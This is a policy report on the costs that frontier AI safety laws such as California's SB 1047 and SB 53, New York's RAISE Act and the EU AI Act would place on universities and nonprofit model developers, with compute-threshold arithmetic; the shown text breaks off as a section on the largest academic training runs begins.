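# What frontier AI safety laws would cost universities and nonprofit labs

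## Frontier AI safety duties and the developers outside industry

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on whoever trains the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. California and New York have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. Legislators mostly had a few large companies in mind, but universities, public research consortia and nonprofit institutes also train general-purpose models, on much smaller budgets. Since 2024, academics have argued over whether the rules would hurt these smaller developers.

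### Some technical terms

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. During training, a computer feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. After enough corrections, the model can write. Developers train models in stages, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, describes for its Olmo 3 models in *Open by design* (2026): a long first pass over broad text (pretraining), a second pass (midtraining), a stage for long documents, and then separate branches that produce either an assistant or a model that reasons step by step.

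Lawmakers measure the size of all this in operations, the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform during training (often abbreviated FLOP). California and New York both draw their line at 10^26 operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion. A line of this kind is a compute threshold, and a model large or capable enough to bring its developer under a given law is a covered model. California's count, as the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has it, takes in the original training run plus any later training that the developer adds. (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws.)

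Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or alter the model without asking the developer, so AI security rules focus heavily on protecting these files.

A model is open-weight if its developer posts those files for anyone to download. Ai2 also publishes its training data, its code and copies of the weights saved partway through training. No developer can take a release back, because other people keep the copies they have downloaded. SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that began the academic dispute, made some allowance for this. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the requirement covered only the copies they still controlled.

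Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. It usually costs a tiny fraction of the original run, so it is the obvious route for a research group that wants a capable model but can't pay to train one. According to the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

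### Four kinds of duty

Security duties concern theft and tampering. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against intruders, including "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with a lot of skill and money, such as a foreign intelligence service.

Testing and audit duties require developers to find out what a model can do and let an outsider check their work. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. They would also have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

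Developers must also report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to someone being hurt. In New York they will have 72 hours to tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In California they have 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to notify the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours.

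Liability duties determine who pays for harm. SB 1047 would have allowed a civil penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, of up to 10% of the market price of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations. An insurance requirement would address the same kind of risk in advance by making the developer pay an annual premium, whether or not harm occurs.

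### The laws so far

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| August 2025 | The EU Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, California's second attempt |
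| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | Hochul signs the final amendments to it |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

After his veto, Newsom convened a working group, and two of its three named leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, came from universities. SB 53 drew on that group's report, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office in the days before the signing. The law is much lighter than the vetoed bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it leaves out the shutdown capability, the duties that applied before training began, the annual outside audit, the 72-hour reporting window and the penalties tied to computing cost. The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation.

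SB 53 also sorts developers into two tiers, and the difference is large for a nonprofit. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It has the same duties, and must also publish and follow a safety framework, provide summaries of its risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from its own internal use of its models. The statute requires the risk summaries only from large frontier developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's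 explainer assigns them to every frontier developer.

New York's final law is nearly the same as California's. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers spending over $100 million on computing, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final amendments replaced that threshold with California's two tiers and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as Pozza and colleagues describe, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

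The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which triggers the heavier safety duties, once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Wiener's office also points out that developers in Europe disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California requires developers to publish theirs.

### Who trains models outside companies

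Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, is probably the closest thing the United States has to a nonprofit frontier lab. It had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on tax filings, reports revenue of $206 million and expenses of $145 million for 2024. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions.

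That backing has become less certain. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was moving from general yearly support to grants for specific proposals, and that they expected it to prefer applied projects to building open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund's strategies were still under development. In the same month, Microsoft hired away Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and three senior colleagues. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, said Farhadi could not pursue the largest models at Ai2 because it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He attributed the difficulty to the price of computing, not to safety laws.

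Ai2 still trains models. It leads a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, with partners at the University of Washington, the University of New Mexico, the University of New Hampshire and the University of Hawai'i at Hilo. Nvidia contributed $77 million, and the rest comes from the National Science Foundation, through a program it describes as filling the gap between individual research grants and large national facilities. GeekWire reported in May 2026 that the project's computing cluster, outside Austin, had begun work. That month Ai2 published an interview in which Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, called open models "fundamental to what we do". Clark was still interim chief executive in August, when Ai2 announced a partnership with the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

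In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. This looks like preparation for larger models. But on November 30 it released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards and meant for studying how models learn. The institute also gets money for applied work, including about $5 million from Google, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a single climate project, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*.

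EleutherAI is far smaller, and now describes itself as a nonprofit institute with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It began in 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and in early 2022 its GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model. Its current work includes openly licensed training data, research on how models learn, and safeguards that still work after an open-weight model is fine-tuned. By February 2025, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote about it, EleutherAI had chosen not to compete to build ever-larger models. The Chronicle named Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI as its funders.

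Public money plays a larger part in Europe. The Swiss AI Initiative joins two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In September 2025 it released Apertus, a fully open model trained on the center's Alps supercomputer, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In an earlier consortium, BigScience, hundreds of researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022.

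University researchers often work inside arrangements like these instead of training a large model under their university's name alone. Hanna Hajishirzi, for instance, co-led Ai2's Olmo project while on the faculty of the University of Washington. So it isn't always obvious which institution a law would treat as the developer.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Would this law hurt universities?" can mean at least three things:

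1. Does a law cover any academic or nonprofit group today? This depends on how large the group's training runs are, and on its revenue and legal form.
2. Could a law cover one later? Groups can grow, computing can get cheaper, and legislators can move the thresholds. SB 53 itself has California's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and its opening findings allow that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually need further legislation.
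3. Does a group lose something even though no law covers it?

A cost that falls on a university because it is the regulated developer is a direct burden. A cost that arrives because the law changed what somebody else does is an indirect burden. SB 1047 contained a fairly clean example of how the indirect kind could arise. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to collect identity and payment details, and keep access records, for any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. A university renting at that scale would have gone through those checks before it had trained anything. (The traffic isn't all one way. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 also provided for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers.)

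Arguments go wrong when they treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. Showing that no university has trained a model with 10^26 operations would answer much of the first question but none of the third. If companies responded to a law by releasing fewer open-weight models, researchers who depend on those models would have a real complaint, but that would not mean that any university faces an audit.

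### The example lab

This report estimates the cost of the duties for a hypothetical lab that is subject to them. The lab spends $30 million a year and trains one open-weight model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, using donated computing worth $150 million. In one version of the example, the lab is part of a private university with $6 billion in yearly revenue, and in the other it is a standalone nonprofit.

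The training run exceeds the 10^26-operation threshold in California and New York by a fifth, and its computing costs more than the $100 million that SB 1047 set as a second condition. The donation would not have kept the lab below that amount, because SB 1047 valued computing at average market prices regardless of who paid. The bill also based its penalties on this valuation, so a first serious violation could have cost the lab up to $15 million, half its yearly budget.

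The $30 million budget is about a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. It is also roughly ten times EleutherAI's revenue, if the $2.8 million figure in Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, an undated third-party profile, is about right. A lab with a $30 million budget can employ a serious training team, but a million dollars would still be a noticeable expense.

The two versions cover both sides of the $500 million revenue test. The university's $6 billion in revenue, which is in the range of the richest American private universities, makes it a large frontier developer unless an exemption applies. The nonprofit stays in the lower tier because its revenue would reach only $180 million even if it had to book the whole donation in one year. The university is private because a public one raises a separate problem. SB 1047, for example, defined the "person" it regulated as a nongovernmental body.

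The example lab is far-fetched in at least one respect, because the computing it receives for one model is worth about as much as Ai2's entire five-year national project. A final run is also rarely the whole expense. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that rate, a $150 million run would require nearly $700 million in additional experiments. The lab must therefore be following someone else's published recipe, and Ai2 says open releases make this kind of saving possible.

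## What university researchers objected to in SB 1047

The best-known academic objection to SB 1047 came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. In an essay published in Fortune on August 6, 2024, about three weeks before the legislature passed the bill, she wrote that it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research".

The same week, faculty, postdocs and graduate students at seven University of California campuses signed a statement opposing SB 1047, as did postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. The signers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", according to CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill. The signers expected the bill to discourage open-source releases that research relies on, and they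 considered its allowances for open-weight models too weak. They also doubted that anyone could yet forecast AI risks or measure dangerous capabilities scientifically.

On August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Senator Wiener a joint letter. No faculty signed it, but EleutherAI is one of the few nonprofits that has trained large language models itself. The three groups welcomed CalCompute, the bill's planned public computing cluster, but objected to vague definitions, a duty to certify things that nobody could responsibly certify, and the power of a proposed new regulator to decide which models the law covered.

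*Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) asks Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Ion Stoica, a computer science professor at Berkeley, is the first signatory listed. By mid-September the list had 228 entries, including nine professors. Most of the others are founders, investors and engineers.

Some academics also organized in support of the bill. On August 7, four professors called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). In early September, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) urged Newsom to sign the bill. That letter has 81 signatories, a little under half of them PhD students. The first two, Stuart Russell and Bin Yu, teach at Berkeley, as Stoica does. Academics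 were divided on the bill, and the number on each side is weak evidence of who was right.

### Li's argument

Li attacked the bill on several fronts, including its silence on deepfakes and bias. Her argument about universities runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can't predict every misuse of a model, but the bill would hold them liable for misuse anyway.
2. The bill would require a "kill switch" in every large model, so people would hesitate to build on models that somebody else could delete.
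3. Academic research and teaching depend on open models.
4. Therefore academic research would suffer.

(She added that academic models were below the bill's threshold at the time, but that more public investment would push them over it.)

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care only against catastrophic "critical harms". It did not require them to foresee every use of a general-purpose model, which nobody in the dispute seriously claimed they could do. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the model made no material contribution. A developer that tested carelessly might have breached this duty if its model then helped someone build a nerve agent, but not if a student used the model to cheat or a fraudster used it to write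 phishing emails.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who replied to Li in an open letter, made much the same point. He added that developers only had to take reasonable safeguards against these harms, and that large companies had already promised much of this in voluntary commitments at the White House and in Seoul.

In fairness to Li, the standard was less clear when she wrote. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized the bill in July as requiring developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Researchers at Caltech called the required confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which also notes that the bill expressly said reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla, EleutherAI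 and Hugging Face knew about that wording but still found it open-ended because it defined assurance only by what it was not. They compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor for assurance that nobody will use it to type a ransom note.

The amendments of August 15 replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. That helped, but it left the problem that nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider reasonable for a technology this new. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted in a comment on the veto letter that developers would protect themselves by copying everyone else's safety practices. The bill did push that way. Among the factors for judging reasonable care was whether a developer's safety plan was worse than the plans of others with comparably powerful models. The example lab, on $30 million a year, could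 therefore have found a court comparing its plan with Google's. (The bill called these factors relevant but not conclusive, so a court could presumably have taken the lab's size into account.)

It is also uncertain how much liability the bill would have added. Wiener (*An Open Letter to the AI Community*, 2024) pointed out that California's Civil Code already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could already try to sue.

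The University of California researchers' complaint about the science of testing is separate from Li's argument, and probably stronger. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar complaint on August 7, writing that AI safety science was in its infancy and that the bill referred developers to federal guidance that did not yet exist. Earlier drafts made the problem worse by requiring developers to specify particular tests before training, when they could not know what the model would be able to do. Russell and colleagues replied that developers were already testing their models under the Seoul commitments, and that a flexible standard would let the methods improve. That is a decent answer for a company with an evaluation team, but a university lab would have had to build or borrow such a team while experts still disagreed about what a good test was.

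### The shutdown requirement

Li's second premise caused the most confusion. She described a mechanism by which a program "can be shut down at any time" and worried that developers would avoid building on such programs.

The final text defines a "full shutdown" as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, any covered model "controlled by a developer", and any derivatives the developer controls. Derivatives include unmodified copies. If a professor downloads a model's weights onto a university server, the professor, not the original developer, controls that copy, so the requirement doesn't cover it. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the same reading for open-weight models.

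It is less clear whether Li misread the bill as it stood on August 6. Wiener had told the AI community in May that the requirement ended once a developer open-sourced a model. At a town hall some time later, he promised an amendment to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The June amendments only partly did so. Brookings explains that they limited the requirement to *derivatives* under the developer's control, but the same definition still listed "a covered model" with no limit. The first part could be read as exempting downloaded copies and the second as including them. The final amendments removed the conflict by adding the control condition to both.

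When Li wrote, some of the bill's text supported her, though the bill's author had publicly said the opposite for more than two months. Marcus then told her that "as I understand the latest version" the requirement did not extend beyond the developer's control. That was already the intention, and by the end of August the wording matched it, because the text that had supported Li was gone.

Some critics kept making the objection after the fix. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's September interview *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open-source code could not track every change to it and make sure an "off switch" still worked. This is true, but the bill on Newsom's desk did not require this. Lemley acknowledged the changes made for the open-source community but still thought compliance would be a significant burden.

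One kill switch requirement stayed in the bill, though Li did not mention it. The bill would have required companies renting out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down whatever a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. CalChamber complained about this on behalf of the cluster operators. A research group renting at that scale could have lost access in the middle of a project. But it would have kept its model weights and could have run them somewhere else, so this threat was much smaller than the one Li described.

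Her third premise, that academia depends on open models, is well supported. The bill's supporters agreed with it. Russell and colleagues wrote that many of them worked with open- and closed-weight models every day, and that open models helped with certain kinds of research. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor who signed the veto letter, made the point specifically about AI safety research. Nothing in the final bill would have stopped a student from downloading a model, studying it or fine-tuning it on a university's budget.

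The objection doesn't show that the shutdown requirement would harm academic research. If nobody can delete a downloaded model, the requirement couldn't harm researchers through their dependence on downloaded models. Academic research could still suffer in some other way.

### What the legislature changed

In his May letter, Wiener conceded that there were "good faith concerns" that the bill as then written could burden smaller developers and academic researchers, the groups it was supposed to protect. He said he was looking for changes that would give them clarity.

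University researchers had reason to worry that the bill would cover them. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, a covered model was either one trained with more than 10^26 operations or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Training methods improve, so a university might eventually match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 with a small fraction of the computing. Under the performance test, the law could have covered that university's model, however little it cost to train. Wiener's letter described covered models as costing over $100 million, but that figure had no legal force at the time.

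The June amendments deleted the performance test and made the $100 million threshold a separate requirement alongside the 10^26 operations, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, attributes the changes to feedback from industry groups. Academics were one constituency among several, so the changes can't be credited to them alone, but this was probably the most valuable change any university got.

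It also came about two months before Li's essay. Li described the bill as regulating models that used a certain amount of computing "or cost $100 million to train". By then the bill joined the two conditions with "and", so it covered considerably fewer models. Marcus objected that she had not made the cost limit clear, and that companies able to spend $100 million on a training run are hardly "little tech".

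The August amendments answered several other complaints. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists them from the side of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Nathan Calvin's list and the June changes come to roughly this:

| Complaint | Earlier wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, cheap models could be covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing |
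| People who adapt a model could become its developer | Fine-tuning with over 25% of the original computing (June) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Developers can't shut down other people's copies | "A covered model", without a limit | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Developers can't promise safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Developers can't choose tests before training | Specific tests set out before training | A testing procedure before training, records of specific tests before release |
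| The new regulator has too much power | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |

The $10 million floor for fine-tuning matters to universities because, as Calvin notes, no agency could have changed it. A group that spent less than that on fine-tuning would have stayed free of developer duties however the state redefined the computing thresholds. The amendments also made clear that only a group's own fine-tuning counted, a useful clarification because people who download an open model often don't know how much fine-tuning earlier users did.

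The nine-member board was to include one person from the open-source community and two academics with expertise in AI. The August changes also favored placing CalCompute within the University of California, but the project depended on the legislature funding it.

Both sides were careless in describing the bill's effect on universities. No clause exempted academics, although Brookings wrote that the bill exempted them. A private university that trained a covered model would have been a developer like any other, and only the thresholds kept private universities out. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, wrote in support of the veto that the bill would divert resources from core academic programs at University of California campuses. It's hard to see how, since the final bill put its safety duties on developers of covered models. It also applied only to nongovernmental bodies,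 which probably left out public campuses altogether.

### The supply of open-weight models

A weaker version of Li's argument, which doesn't depend on a kill switch, still applies after all of these amendments. Universities mostly use open models that companies pay to train and release voluntarily. If a law makes release riskier, the company may keep its next model private, which would burden researchers indirectly by leaving them with nothing to download.

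The University of California statement came closer to this argument than Li's essay did, because it raised the concern that the bill would chill releases. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, wrote in a comment on the veto letter, "Don't make people scared to develop and release open source models." As a model supplier, Meta told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage releases like its own Llama models, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, written about an earlier draft, warned that compliance costs alone might discourage companies.

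The bill's text supports this argument. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer's safety plan also had to address what others might do to the model after release. These rules are harder on open-weight developers than on companies that keep their weights private, because a company that serves a model through its own website can watch for abuse, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Brookings cites evidence that committed people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Releasing a model's weights might therefore pose an unreasonable risk even if hosting the same model would not.

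(The definition of a derivative has an odd gap here. It lists unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone fine-tuned at a cost of *more* than $10 million but with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned more cheaply, which is what almost any university would produce, isn't on the list. This looks like a drafting slip. The original developer might still have been liable, if the underlying model had materially enabled the harm.)

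Supporters of the bill accepted part of this criticism. Russell and colleagues wrote that liability would give developers a reason not to release open-weight models "in cases where the risks are real and unreasonable". They conceded that companies might think harder about releases in general, which they said "would not be a bad thing". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, replied to Li in Fortune with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise".

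The two sides agreed that some releases might not happen but disagreed about which ones. Russell and colleagues argued that a developer deterred by liability must itself believe that the risk of catastrophe is too high. This doesn't follow, because a company that gives a model away collects only a small part of the benefit, so liability could deter a release whose total benefits outweigh its risks.

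Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model is worth $5 million to the company in reputation and free improvements, and $50 million to the universities and small firms that would use it. The expected harm is $8 million, and the law makes the company pay for all of it. The company would lose $3 million by releasing the model, so it keeps the model private, even though a release would leave everyone together $47 million better off. Legal fees and fear of an unpredictable jury would also discourage release.

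If the expected harm in the example were $100 million and the company faced no liability, it would release the model for its $5 million gain, even though the harm to other people would far exceed the users' gain. The bill's supporters had this case in mind. Which kind of case is more common depends on how dangerous the largest open models are, and experts disagreed about that. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. Bengio answered Li with the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale, against the developer's terms of use and with no way to recall it.

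The bill limited how much universities could lose this way, because it applied only to models whose training computing cost over $100 million, and the state could not lower that figure by regulation. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations when it wrote its statement. The bill would not have covered any open model that students and researchers were using in 2024, or later ones that cost less than the limit. The loss would have fallen on the part of academic AI that needs the very largest open models, for example to study capabilities or failures that smaller models don't have.

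### Open-weight releases since the veto

Stoica made the most testable prediction. He told The Markup in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models on Chatbot Arena, an evaluation Stoica helped devise, were already Chinese.

China moved ahead in open-weight models even though Newsom vetoed the bill. In January 2025, less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model stronger than the American open-weight models of the day. Stoica's prediction was about what would happen if the bill passed, so R1 doesn't refute it. But the outcome he warned of had causes other than SB 1047, so a similar change would have been weak evidence against the law if Newsom had signed it.

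American developers also kept releasing open models. OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, published two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Ai2's continuing releases include Olmo 3 and the tiny Olmicro family. Apertus, a Swiss model, came out in September 2025.

None of this tests the claim that *liability* reduces supply, because SB 1047 never took effect and the releases show only what developers did without it. Under the bill, developers might have released just as much, or they might have kept the largest models private. Apertus and Ai2's models are even weaker evidence, since they are too small for the bill to have covered. Releases under SB 53, California's later law, wouldn't test the claim either, because that law doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

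A proper test of the University of California researchers' worry would need a liability rule in force and a comparison of how the same companies treat models just above and just below its threshold. If they kept publishing the smaller models but began to withhold the larger ones, that would be good evidence for the worry. Until then, the predicted direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

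### Interests on both sides

Several of the academics had a stake in the bill beyond their research. Li had founded an AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). She did not mention the company in her essay, though Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, that she was reportedly developing a startup.

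Stoica co-founded two AI companies, Databricks and Anyscale, according to The AI Conference's *Ion Stoica*, but he signed the veto letter only as a Berkeley professor. Databricks has released an open model and helps businesses customize others, including Meta's, so it benefits from cheap access to open models. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor while he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which was campaigning against the bill. Hugging Face, which signed the August letter with EleutherAI, earns its money from hosting and sharing models.

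The supporters had ties as well. Fortune disclosed under Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it. Both letters from supporting academics appeared on the website that carried Wiener's own letter and Calvin's defense of the amendments, so they were at least partly campaign documents. Russell directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group whose executive director also signed, and laws that require safety testing tend to create demand for safety researchers. Marcus signed his reply to Li as the author of *Taming Silicon Valley*, and the book gave him an obvious interest in regulation. Jan Alberts, who signed the veto letter, alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but named nobody.

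## Whether any academic training run reaches the compute and cost thresholds

No university or nonprofit lab appears to have trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, and none has come close. The largest well-documented academic run produced Apertus 1.5, the 2026 update of the Swiss model, and used roughly 7% of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Li wrote in 2024 that academic models were below that threshold, and two years later they still would be. The same Swiss run reached about 71% of Europe's threshold, which is ten times lower.

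### What counts toward each threshold

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, valued at the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Under the bill text that AGORA archives, developers would have made a reasonable estimate of this cost themselves. The $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

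SB 53 has no cost condition. It applies only to foundation models, meaning models that learn from broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks, so a university could presumably use 10^26 operations to train a weather model without becoming a frontier developer. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a foundation model and intends to use enough computing to meet the threshold. The example lab would therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of its run.

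Lawyers have described New York's threshold in different ways. On January 2, 2026, Loring (2026) wrote in *New York's RAISE Act* that the final law would cover models with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing, along with some models trained on a larger model's output. Legislators introduced the amendments a few days later. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with one that contains neither the cost condition nor the clause about a larger model's output.

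The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses California's wording to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also calls the two laws' scopes "identical", apart from a few qualifiers in New York's.

The EU Act counts computing more broadly, applying its threshold of 10^25 operations to the cumulative computing behind a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that total includes training and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. If a developer merges several models into one, the training of all of them counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of synthetic data that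 anyone can download, and this last exclusion helps open projects.

These guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does match them.

### The price of 10^26 operations

To turn operations into money, a lab needs to know how fast a chip works, how much of that speed training really uses, and what an hour on the chip costs. The H100, an Nvidia chip that many labs have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the European Commission's worked examples. Real training wastes much of this, because chips wait for data and for each other. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak. Then:

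10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours

At $2 per H100-hour, the run costs $139 million. It costs less than $100 million if the hourly price is under about $1.44. A lab with a thousand H100s would need nearly eight years to finish the run, and finishing in three months would require about 32,000 H100s.

The Commission's examples assume 50% use instead of 40%, which cuts the run to 56 million hours. Switching to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, makes a bigger difference. They have a peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so the run would need 31 million hours at 40% use. Ai2's new cluster uses a version of these chips, according to *OMAI compute now live* (Ai2, 2026).

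| Chip and share of peak speed | Hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 | Cost at $4 | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million | $278 million | $1.44 |
| H100, 50% | 56 million | $112 million | $169 million | $225 million | $1.78 |
| Blackwell, 40% | 31 million | $62 million | $93 million | $123 million | $3.24 |

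(The hourly prices are assumptions that show how the total moves. They are not quotes from cloud providers for late 2026.)

On Blackwell chips, a run just over 10^26 operations would have met SB 1047's cost condition only if the chips rented for more than about $3.24 an hour. At $3 an hour, the run would have met the operations condition but not the cost condition, so the developer would have had no obligations under the bill.

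Chips can also calculate up to twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, and neither California text distinguishes between them, so a lab that trained this way could reach 10^26 operations for perhaps half the money. Lower-precision training and falling rental prices would both have made SB 1047 easier to avoid, but neither helps a developer avoid SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

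The example lab's $150 million for 1.2 × 10^26 operations corresponds to renting H100s at $1.80 an hour, or Blackwell chips at about $4.05. If Blackwell chips rented for less than $2.70 an hour, SB 1047 would not have covered the lab, but SB 53 would still make it a frontier developer.

By the same arithmetic, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million on H100s at $2 an hour, or $9 million on Blackwell chips at $3. That is a lot for a university department but not for a national research program. The American threshold is out of reach for nearly everyone outside industry. Spending the entire $152 million budget of Ai2's project on H100s at $2 an hour would buy about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for one run just over the threshold. But that money has to support five years of work at several institutions.

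### The largest academic runs

Most academic groups publish the size of their model and the amount of text they trained it on. The usual way to estimate the operations from these is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

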